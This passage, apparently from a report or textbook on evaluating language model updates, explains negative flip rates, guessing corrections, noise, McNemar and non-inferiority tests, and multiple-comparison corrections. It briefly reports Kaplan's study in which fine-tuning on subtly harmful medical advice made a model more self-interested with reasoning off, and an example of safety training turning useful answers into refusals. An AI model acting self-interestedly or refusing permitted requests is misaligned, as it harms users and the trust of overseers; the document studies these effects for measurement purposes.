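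Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that gains often can't make up for losses, because new knowledge about one US president doesn't help a user who asks about another. This is truer of facts than of skills. If the 1,000 questions were all long division problems, most people would accept losing 60 correct answers to gain 80 others.

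The 60 losses can be turned into at least four different rates:

| Rate | What it divides the losses by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate (NFR) | All 1,000 questions | 6.0% |
| Conditional NFR | The 800 that the old model got right | 7.5% |
| Negative flip impact | The 180 that the new model got wrong | 33.3% |
| Relative NFR | The 144 losses expected from unrelated models | 41.7% |

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the NFR as a share of all items. This puts it on the same scale as accuracy, so 8 points gained minus 6 points lost gives the 2-point rise in the average. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use "NFR" for the conditional rate, which better describes the risk to a customer whose task works today. When they compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions,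 the old model got 1,245 right and the new one got 365 of those wrong. The NFR is 12.2 per cent by the first definition and 29.3 per cent by the second, so rates from two papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

Negative flip impact is the share of the new model's errors that the old model got right. In the example, an error that a user runs into has a one-in-three chance of being one of these. But the share can also rise because the new model improved. If the new model had corrected another 60 of the old model's errors while losing the same 60 answers, its errors would have fallen to 120 and the impact would have risen to 50 per cent.

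Relative NFR, also from Yan and colleagues, adjusts for the accuracy of both models. If the new model's errors were independent of the old model's, it would fail on 18 per cent of the 800 questions the old model got right, or 144. It got only 60 of them wrong, because two models tend to fail on the same questions.

Yan and colleagues at Amazon worked on image recognition, where a new version of photo software, for example, can mislabel pictures that the old version got right. They found that two copies of the same network, trained on the same images from different random starting points, were both 78.3 per cent accurate but differed on 10.4 per cent of the test images. If half of those differences were losses, replacing one copy with the other would give an NFR of 5.2 per cent without changing accuracy.

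They also showed that developers can reduce flips without making the model more accurate. When they trained a smaller network to imitate the old model, with extra weight on the images the old model had got right, the NFR fell from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while the error rate rose from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. In 2021, Yuqing Xie and colleagues extended the study of negative flips to language processing in *Regression Bugs Are in Your Model!* In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues proposed MUSCLE, a method meant to reduce flips between versions of a large language model. It trains an adapter, a small added component, to make the new version compatible with the old.

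### Allowing for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a flip may mean only that the old model guessed well and the new one guessed badly. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens. They assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the *k* options at random. A random guess is wrong *k* − 1 times out of *k*, so there should be one lucky guess for every *k* − 1 wrong answers. If *a* is the model's accuracy, the share of all questions that it got right by luck is

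$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

The old model in the example got 200 questions wrong, so about 67 of its 800 right answers were luck. Harmon and colleagues then assume that the new model gets these 67 wrong at its usual rate of 18 per cent, which makes 12 flips. Written as shares of all questions, with *F* for the NFR, the correction is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{old}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{new}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

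So 1.2 of the 6 points of losses come from guessing, and 4.8 remain. Subtracting the same 1.2 points from the gains reduces them from 8 points to 6.8, so the difference between gains and losses is still 2 points.

The result is a share of all questions, including those the old model got wrong or guessed correctly. To find the share of the old model's knowledge that was lost, one can divide the result by the maximum possible forgetting, Harmon and colleagues' term for the old model's accuracy minus its share of lucky guesses. Here that maximum is 73.3 per cent, so the new model lost about 6.5 per cent of the old model's knowledge.

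*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) contains a mistake in its example of the adjustment for guessing. In the example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 per cent, with raw forgetting of 10 per cent, and the adjusted figure is given as "about 6%". By the formula, guessing accounts for 0.2 ÷ 3 × 0.3, or 2 points, which leaves 8 per cent, so code tested on this example should return 8. The 6 per cent figure also appears in the version published at the ICLR conference.

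The formula's assumptions matter more than the slip. It assumes that the questions on which the old model guessed are no harder than the rest for the new model, which is probably false. Suppose the new model knows everything the old one knew and a little more, so that both guess on the same 240 questions. The old model guesses right on a quarter of them, and the new model guesses wrong on three quarters of those, which makes 45 flips from right to wrong. Guessing would then explain 45 of the 60 losses, but the formula would have removed only 12.

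The guesses may also be related, which has the opposite effect. A new model derived from the old one may make the same guess when it doesn't know the answer, for example because both prefer option C. If the two always guessed alike, guessing would cause no flips and all 60 losses would be real. Models also don't always guess evenly among the options. If they could usually rule out two of the four, *k* would in effect be 2, and the formula would attribute 3.6 points to chance instead of 1.2. The adjusted 4.8 per cent is therefore a rough estimate, and the raw count should appear beside it. Asking each question several times would give better evidence, as the next section explains.

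The correction is still a useful warning when scores are close to chance. Sheng and Lu report that Qwen2.5 got 61 of the 136 GPQA questions wrong that Qwen2 had got right, a conditional NFR of 45 per cent. But Qwen2 was right on only 30 per cent of the 448 questions, and guessing would give 25 per cent. The losses are 13.6 per cent of all the questions, less than the 15.6 per cent the formula gives for guessing alone, so the adjusted forgetting is zero.

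### What models lost in post-training

Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after some further training. They used 12 public benchmarks, which they divided into about 100 smaller tests. These are some of the overall results from the 2025 version, adjusted for guessing:

| Trained model | Further training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
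| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | Pretraining on code | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B) | Instruction tuning | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama (8B) | Reasoning, from a base model | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| s1.1 (32B) | Reasoning, small dataset | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| OpenThinker (7B) | Reasoning, large dataset | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| OpenMath2 (8B) | Mathematics, large dataset | 28.8% | 4.2% |
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | Reinforcement learning | 1.3% | 1.4% |

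Qwen2.5-Coder's average fell by less than 1.5 points, though it lost more than 7 per cent of the answers and gained about 6 per cent. Llama's average hardly moved during instruction tuning, despite large changes in both directions. It lost 7.3 per cent and gained 19.3 per cent in mathematics, but lost 25.3 per cent and gained 3.9 per cent in the category that Harmon and colleagues call culture.

The "culture" category contains only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, so its name is broader than what it measures. Base models also saw a few worked examples in their prompts to teach them the answer format, while instruction-tuned models did not. Some of Llama's loss may therefore come from the change of prompt, just as the chat template may have affected the grammar scores in Chen and Jumelet's experiment.

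The 2026 version defines forgetting as low when it is under 10 per cent, moderate from 10 to 20 and high above 20. By this standard, most of the training caused low or moderate forgetting. Harmon and colleagues take this as evidence against the common belief that training a model in several stages necessarily destroys much of what it learned before. Training on a small set of reasoning examples caused few gains or losses. Results with large sets varied widely, and none of the amount of data, the starting model or the model's size explained the variation. But models trained on a mixture of subjects tended to lose less and gain more than those trained on one.

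They also report that larger models forget less. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder support this when losses are measured as a share of what each model knew before the training. For models of 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, those shares are about 13, 13, 11 and 9 per cent. The raw losses of 6.8, 7.6, 8.0 and 6.4 per cent don't show this clearly, because the larger models knew more before the training.

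OpenMath2 appeared to lose more than half of its starting model's knowledge, but that knowledge may still have been there. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers from models with narrow training and found that some failures came from the format. A model might write out a number when the prompt asked for the letter beside it, or put its answer inside Python code, and the scoring program would count a right answer as wrong. The 2026 version therefore adds a check of the answers by a language model. *CapTrack* (2026) treats such failures as a separate type of forgetting. It tests separately what a model can do, how it behaves by default and whether it follows a required protocol.

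A list of flips makes this kind of check practical because it shows which answers got worse, which a fall in an average does not. An evaluator can read all 60 lost answers in the example in an afternoon and sort them into wrong facts, faulty reasoning, refusals and formatting errors.

### Predicting which answers an update will lose

Sheng and Lu studied updates that ordinary users might have installed. They compared five pairs of instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair from one family, on six benchmarks. Two were multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two were in mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and two in programming (HumanEval and MBPP). They treated a sixth pair, Llama 2 and Llama 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger. This table gives the change in accuracy, in points, and the conditional NFR on three of the benchmarks:

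| Update | MMLU-Pro: change | Flips | MATH: change | Flips | MBPP: change | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +7.5 | 5.2% | +2.8 | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +23.6 | 20.0% | +2.2 | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +1.8 | 55.2% | +9.4 | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +19.6 | 6.1% | +8.5 | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +32.0 | 17.7% | +15.0 | 12.9% |

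Llama 3.1 scored almost 24 points higher than Llama 3 on MATH, but it gave wrong answers to a fifth of the questions Llama 3 had got right. The new version of Mistral scored slightly higher than the old one on the same test, but it failed more than half of the questions the old one had got right. The rates on MMLU-Pro are high partly because the models had to choose an option without reasoning first. Sheng and Lu chose this set-up to compare warning signs, and it doesn't show how well the models can do.

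They wanted to find a warning sign that a particular answer had flipped. One candidate was the new model's confidence, meaning the probability that it gives to its chosen option or, for a longer answer, the average log-probability of its words. Others compared the two versions. Likelihood drift, for example, measures how much more probable the new model finds its own answer than the old model does. For an answer *y* with *T* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

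$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{new}}(y) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y)\right]$$

A related sign, token-level KL, compares the probabilities the two models give to all likely next words at each step. Representation drift compares the models' internal states.

Sheng and Lu measured how well each sign separated flips from kept answers among the questions the old model had got right. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen flip ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen kept answer, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They used confidence as the baseline for the other signs.

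On MMLU-Pro, confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 for all five updates, and the other practical signs rarely added much. Comparing the two models' option probabilities gave almost perfect scores, but that is close to circular, because if the old model was right and the new model picks another option, the answer has flipped by definition. Sheng and Lu rightly keep this measure out of the main comparison.

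Confidence was less useful on harder mathematics and on code. On MATH, likelihood drift raised the score by 0.06 to 0.08 for three of the updates and made almost no difference for Llama and the older Qwen pair. On the programming tests, likelihood drift and token-level KL helped more often than the other signs, but they made the predictions worse for some updates. Combining several signs was rarely better than using the best one alone.

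Sheng and Lu suggest that the type of answer explains the pattern. A multiple-choice answer is one decision, and a low-confidence decision is more likely to be wrong. A program consists of many decisions, and one mistake can make it fail even when the rest is fluent and high-confidence. This is plausible, but they offer it only as a hypothesis. It also doesn't explain why the best sign changed between updates on the same test. Some of that variation may be noise, since each update had only 10 to 17 flips on HumanEval.

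The difficulty of a question for the old model doesn't fully explain flips either. Low confidence in the old model predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84, but less well on HumanEval, with scores of 0.44 to 0.64.

In real use, nobody knows in advance which questions the old model would get right. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong, and doesn't separate these from flips. The score for likelihood drift sometimes fell less. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 on HumanEval, it fell only from 0.80 to 0.76.

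### Sending risky requests back to the old model

If a developer could identify likely flips, the old model could answer those requests instead. Sheng and Lu tried this by sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. They report three cases:

| Update and test | Flips repaired, using confidence | Flips repaired, comparing versions | Change in accuracy, comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
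| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 → 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Choosing requests at random would repair about 10 per cent of the flips, so the signs carried some information. But returning requests to the old model also brings back its mistakes. In the 1,000-question example, sending back a random 100 questions would recover 6 lost answers on average and lose 8 gained ones, so accuracy would fall by 0.2 points. Fallback raises accuracy only if the chosen requests contain more losses than gains, which is hard when the new model is better overall.

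Only the Gemma case shows a clear benefit, and it is small. The method repaired 5 of 17 flips, for a net gain of 1.8 points, or about three programming problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the sign for each case after seeing the results, so a developer would need separate data to choose one for a new update. The sign that worked for Gemma requires the old model to write an answer and both models to score it, so both must run on every request. Fallback may still make sense where a new mistake does much more harm than an old one, for example in software that already has safeguards against the old model's known errors.

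### Objectives without a right answer

Negative flips are easy to define when every answer is right or wrong. Harmlessness, tone and helpfulness usually come as grades, so an evaluator has to choose a threshold *t* for an acceptable answer. An item is then a negative flip if

$$s_{\text{old}} \ge t \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{new}} < t$$

where *s* is the score of each model's answer. The choice of threshold can change which answers count. Here are five imaginary answers that a judge has graded for harmlessness from 0 to 10:

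| Answer | Old score | New score | Threshold 6 | Threshold 7 | Threshold 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| B | 7 | 6 | Kept | Lost | Never had |
| C | 10 | 7 | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| D | 8 | 2 | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| E | 5 | 1 | Never had | Never had | Never had |

Only answer D is a flip at every threshold. At a threshold of 7, answer B counts as a flip even though its score fell by only one point, while answer C fell by three points and doesn't count. Answer E went from doubtful to seriously harmful, but it doesn't count as a flip at any threshold because the old answer had already failed.

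The threshold should therefore reflect what the scores mean in practice. People could read a sample of answers from both models, without knowing which model wrote which, and mark those they would not allow a product to give. The evaluator can then set the threshold where the judge's scores best match these decisions, and should do so before counting any flips. Reporting the count at neighbouring thresholds will show how much it depends on the threshold chosen. To catch cases like E, the report should also list every answer whose score fell by more than a set amount, such as three points, whichever side of the threshold it started on.

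An unreliable judge creates flips much as guessing does. Suppose both models' answers are all acceptable, but the judge wrongly fails 5 per cent of them at random. It will pass the old answer and fail the new one in 4.75 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.05), and report about as many gains. The flips would look like a serious regression even though every new answer was acceptable. Harmon and colleagues' formula can't correct this, because it depends on the number of options in a multiple-choice question. The evaluator can have people regrade the apparent flips, along with a sample of the kept answers to find losses that the judge missed.

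Evaluators should count flips on harmful and harmless prompts separately, like the two kinds of refusal error in the second section. If safety training turns 50 harmful answers and 30 useful ones into refusals, reporting a net gain of 20 would give losing a useful answer the same weight as preventing a harmful one.

When each answer is scored separately for harmlessness and helpfulness, the evaluator can also check whether the gains and losses occur on the same prompts. If helpfulness fell mainly where harmlessness rose, the two objectives may conflict on those requests, as with the pyrotechnics question in the first section. If most of the losses are on unrelated requests, such as cookery questions, the training probably reduced helpfulness more than the safety gain required.

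## Telling a real regression from noise

Running the same model twice can change its scores on some questions. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on the same 25,282 questions with the same command, and 1.3 per cent of its scores changed. When they switched to other hardware or software that should have made no difference, up to 2.8 per cent changed. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and a small rounding difference can lead the model to produce a different word. None of these reruns made the model significantly worse. A fall in a score is therefore evidence of a regression only if it is larger than noise would produce.

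### Where the noise comes from

| Source | What varies | Does asking each question again reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Another equally good test would have had easier or harder questions | No |
| Random decoding | The model chooses its words partly at random | Yes |
| Scorer | A judge can grade the same answer differently | Only the random part |
| Training seed | Another run on the same data would have produced a slightly different model | No |

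Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two sources:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between questions} + \text{variance between answers to the same question}$$

If a model answers every question *K* times and the evaluator averages the results, the variance from randomness in the answers shrinks to 1/*K* of its size, while the variance from the choice of questions stays the same. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a case in which the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the variance from randomness twice as large as the variance from the choice of questions. In that case, averaging two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds.

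Repeated answers help more when two models are compared question by question on the same test, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and much of the variance between questions cancels. Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, for the difference to be significant if the evaluator treats their scores as independent samples. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

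Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove decoding noise. A model that gets one question right 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent of the time may, at temperature zero, always get the first right and the second wrong. This removes the randomness but increases the differences between questions, and the model no longer behaves as it does in use.

The scorer may add little random noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning made models more self-interested or more willing to comply with harmful requests. When the judge model labelled 600 answers a second time, it gave the same label in 98.5 per cent of cases, and the judge accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability in a comparison. Adding questions would have improved precision more than using a better judge. But repeating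 a measurement can't remove an error that the scorer makes every time. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent.

A company deciding whether to release a particular model can ignore variation between training seeds, since its customers will get that model, but a claim that a training method lowers arithmetic scores needs several runs with different seeds. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compares a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning with the full form over eight pairs of runs. On the Spider test, the average difference was 0.3 points, but the runs varied so much that the confidence interval ran from −2.0 to +2.6.

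### Comparing answers in pairs

In the previous section's example, a new model lost 60 of the old model's correct answers and gained 80 others on a test of 1,000 questions. The two models agreed on the other 860, so only the 140 flips can show which model is better. If the update made no real difference, each flip was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

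$$\chi^2 = \frac{(\text{lost} - \text{gained})^2}{\text{lost} + \text{gained}} = \frac{(60-80)^2}{140} \approx 2.86$$

A value this large or larger would occur about 9 per cent of the time by luck, so p is about 0.09. (Exact coin-toss probabilities, which are better when flips are few, give 0.11.) The 95 per cent confidence interval gives the same verdict in more useful units:

$$2.0 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.14 - 0.02^2}{1000}} = 2.0 \pm 2.3 \text{ points}$$

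The true change could range from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 4.3. Treating the two accuracies as separate samples would discard information and widen the interval to ±3.4 points. If the same 2-point gain had come from 10 losses and 30 gains, the interval would be ±1.2 points and p would be below 0.002. When a report gives only accuracies, Wang suggests using the standard error of one model's score as a rough guide to the standard error of the difference. In the original example, this gives a standard error of 1.3 points, close to the correct 1.2.

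The flip rate also determines how many questions a test needs. To detect a true change δ with 80 per cent power, meaning in 80 per cent of attempts, at the usual 5 per cent significance level,

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \text{flip rate}}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.14}{0.01^2} \approx 11{,}000$$

for a change of 1 point. A 2-point change needs a quarter as many, about 2,750. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a 3-point difference. (The example contains a slip. With the variances and correlation it assumes, the answer is about 730.)

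Large tests can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues, at Amazon, studied compressed models, which use less precise numbers to run more cheaply. One compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.79 points lower than the original on 25,282 questions (p was about 0.00002), with flips on 9.0 per cent of them. Another had flips on 8.7 per cent but scored 0.04 points higher. A high flip rate therefore doesn't prove a regression, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right may cancel out. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which checks only for losses and halves the p-value when the score falls. This is legitimate if the evaluator chooses it before seeing whether the score rose or fell.

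Questions on which the models never disagree use computing time without helping to tell the models apart. When Kübler and colleagues asked the original Llama each MMLU-Pro question ten times, the result never varied on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. The remaining questions still contained 86 and 89 per cent of the flips (changes between right and wrong answers) for two compressed models. Alignment training, however, may damage an ability that was previously perfect, so developers should be more cautious about dropping questions that the old model always got right.

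### Questions that belong together

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller's remedy is to treat each passage as a cluster. If *dᵢ* is −1 for a lost answer, +1 for a gained one and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}}\Big(\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{cluster}} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

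The formula adds up losses within the same passage before squaring them, which makes the standard error larger. In results from Anthropic's models, clustering raised the standard error of a single model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. DROP was therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, but rose by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. Reworded versions of a question also form a cluster. Kaplan had another model write six reworded versions of each question in two of the tests, and resampled whole questions to calculate the intervals.

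*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Estimates for the larger population have wider error bars because they account for chance in which questions were drawn, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant on the benchmark but not in general. A company whose customers send the same 500 requests every day may need only accuracy on those requests, but a claim that alignment weakened a model's reasoning has to be tested against the larger population. NIST also recommends considering mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each language model. In tests on 22 language models, they gave narrower error bars, but they rely on more assumptions.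 For the standard methods, *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired and clustered comparisons with statistical routines that are all decades old.

### Which individual answers really changed

McNemar's test shows whether gains outnumber losses overall, but not which of the 60 lost answers reflect a lasting change. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, addresses this with the Reliable Change Index, which psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. Cacioli tested two pairs of models, Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7.

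The calculation has four steps, shown here with the Llama results:

1. For each question, find *p*, the share of the ten answers that were right.
2. Estimate the reliability *r* of these shares by splitting the ten answers into two sets of five, correlating the two sets across all the questions and adjusting for their smaller size. Llama 3 had a reliability of 0.973 and Llama 3.1 had 0.966.
3. Convert each reliability into a standard error of measurement, SD(*p*) × √(1 − *r*), which gives 0.058 and 0.062. Combine the two:

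$$S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{0.058^2 + 0.062^2} \approx 0.085$$

4. Divide each question's change by this number:

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. To qualify, a share must change by more than 0.167 for Llama or 0.107 for Qwen. Since the shares move in steps of a tenth, a reliable change for either model is at least two answers in ten.

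| Update and questions counted | Improved | Deteriorated | No reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → 3.1, all 2,000 | 11.0% | 10.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1, 952 after exclusions | 33.7% | 28.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5 → 3, all 2,000 | 15.3% | 12.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 → 3, 652 after exclusions | 46.9% | 39.0% | 14.1% |

Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, which hid many losses on individual questions. Llama's accuracy fell in physics and Qwen's fell in law, while each improved in the other three subjects. Qwen's 12.7 per cent is close to the result from Sheng and Lu, who used one answer per question and found that the same update lost 12.2 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions.

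The exclusions remove questions that both versions got wrong all ten times (floor) or right all ten times (ceiling), which makes the update look far more disruptive. The same 560 Qwen questions changed in both rows, but they make up 28 per cent of the full test and 86 per cent of what remains after the exclusions. The percentage rises because the rule removes only questions that did not change. A user whose question worked ten times out of ten before and after the update should count as unaffected, so the figures for all 2,000 questions better describe the risk. The Llama figures conflict, because the percentages in the first row come to 426 changed questions and those in the second to 591, although the exclusions should not alter the number.

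A more serious problem is that the method uses one standard error for every question. Llama 3 got 1,430 of the 2,000 questions either always right or always wrong, and these apparently noiseless questions pull the average error down. The method then applies that low average to questions on which the model wavers. If a model hasn't changed at all, the chance that two sets of ten answers differ by two or more is as follows:

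| True chance of a right answer | False "reliable change" |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 70% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% |

The intended false-alarm rate was 5 per cent. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the cutoff would have to be a change of five answers in ten to stay below that rate. Cacioli reports that using separate errors for easy and hard questions found even more reliable change, and concludes that the single error is conservative. The binomial probabilities in the table contradict that conclusion for any question on which the model's answers often vary between right and wrong.

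However, most of the reported changes are too large for this noise to explain. If a model's underlying performance on a question had not changed, its result would move by four or more answers in ten at most 12 per cent of the time, yet 84 per cent of Qwen's reported changes and 71 per cent of Llama's were at least that large. Half of Qwen's changes were nine or more answers in ten. The evidence for many real gains and losses is therefore strong for Qwen and weaker for Llama, and the exact percentages are probably too high for both.

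Cacioli also compared the counts with chance by shuffling the version labels. Qwen's 306 improvements just exceeded the cutoff of 299, but its 254 deteriorations did not. Randomly swapping "old" and "new" for whole questions keeps all 560 changes and makes about half of them improvements and half deteriorations, which would produce a cutoff of about 299. The shuffle therefore tests whether gains outnumber losses, much as McNemar's test does, and doesn't show that the losses were noise. Kaplan's null test is better suited to finding false changes because it compares two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Kaplan did this for self-interest in 40 model set-ups, and the 95 per cent interval wrongly excluded zero in two of them, the number expected by chance.

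Repeated answers reveal changes that a single answer misses. Cacioli also compared the Llama versions using one answer per question at temperature zero, and 179 of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed did not flip. The single answers flipped on 329 questions, and the index classed 83 of these as showing no reliable change. The paper's abstract describes the 83 as 25 per cent of unchanged questions, but they are 25 per cent of the flips and about 5 per cent of the unchanged questions.

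### Why "no significant drop" is not "no drop"

Suppose a developer tests an update on 200 questions. The new model gets 16 questions wrong that the old model got right, and 12 right that the old model got wrong. The 2-point drop is not significant (p = 0.45), but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 7.2 points to a gain of 3.2, so the test was too small to rule out a serious regression. Even a worse model could show "no significant drop" on a small enough test.

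A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the new model is worse by at least a margin *m*, the largest loss the developer would accept, and the model passes only if the data rule this out:

$$\text{observed change} - 1.96 \times \text{SE} > -m$$

With the factor 1.96, a model whose true loss equals the margin has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. Many studies accept a 5 per cent chance and use 1.645 instead. The four results below have a margin of 2 points and flips on 14 per cent of questions, and the second is the 1,000-question example.

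| Questions | Change (95% interval) | Significant drop? | Passes at a 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −2.0 (−7.2 to +3.2) | No | No |
| 1,000 | +2.0 (−0.3 to +4.3) | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | −5.0 (−7.3 to −2.7) | Yes | No |
| 20,000 | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.3) | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the loss is real but too small to matter to the developer. *NOLLI* (2026) reports a similar case from a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean. Four of 12 models showed a significant difference between the languages on McNemar's test, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, within a margin of 10. A margin that wide would be of little use for judging regressions, since few developers would accept a loss of 9 points.

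The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any loss will pass if the margin is chosen to fit it. *PRISM* (2026) used a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known, so it labels the analysis exploratory, even though all five comparisons passed. The developer can also report the largest change the data cannot exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this, and notes that such a bound rules out larger effects but does not establish equivalence.

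Few claims meet this standard. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had stated a numerical margin in advance or came with the individual answers on the relevant tests.

Singh also calculated how many questions such a claim needs. If flips affect 14 per cent of questions, the typical rate for compressed models on MMLU, the formula gives 962 questions for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. With that many questions, a model whose accuracy is unchanged has an 80 per cent chance of passing a non-inferiority test at the 5 per cent level. Singh presents the figures as requirements for equivalence, which means ruling out a gain of that size as well as a loss. The same model would have only a 60 per cent chance of passing an equivalence test, and raising that to 80 per cent for a 2-point margin takes about 3,000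 questions. A model with a small true loss needs more questions. If it is really 1 point worse and the margin is 2, only 1 point separates the true loss from the margin, so the test requires 8,656 questions.

Passing also doesn't show how a model behaves under conditions that weren't tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice that was three-quarters subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model declined self-interested options almost as often as a copy trained on correct advice. The difference was −1.2 points, with an interval from −3.2 to +1.4, so it would have passed at a margin of 5 points. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points worse.

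### False alarms across many metrics

A score vector with 20 objectives gives luck 20 chances to produce a regression. If the metrics are independent and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5 per cent level is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Real metrics often overlap, which usually lowers the chance of at least one false alarm across 20 tests but leaves it well above 5 per cent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests. A change in any one metric then counts as significant only if p < 0.0025, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5 per cent, whether or not the metrics are related.

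The Bonferroni correction also makes tests miss more real regressions. A loss that a single test would detect 80 per cent of the time is now detected only 41 per cent of the time. Restoring the 80 per cent rate takes 1.9 times as many questions, so the 11,000 needed to detect a 1-point change become about 21,000. Holm's correction gives the same protection against false alarms and misses slightly fewer regressions. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.001 and 0.0026, Bonferroni would report one regression and Holm two. Developers can reduce missed regressions further by naming a few main metrics in advance and correcting only for those.

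Kübler and colleagues propose three tests for whether anything got worse. One pools all the flips, one uses the benchmark with the most significant drop, and one combines the p-values from every benchmark. Pooling is best at finding a small loss spread across many benchmarks, but it can miss a loss confined to one. For one compressed Llama, the pooled test gave p = 0.21 and the largest-drop test gave p = 0.014. They count a model as degraded if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, which could raise the false-alarm rate to 15 per cent. They also applied this rule to 17 model variants, so an isolated p-value of 0.014 is weak evidence. Showing that a model is no worse on any objective requires a different kind of joint test, which a later section covers.

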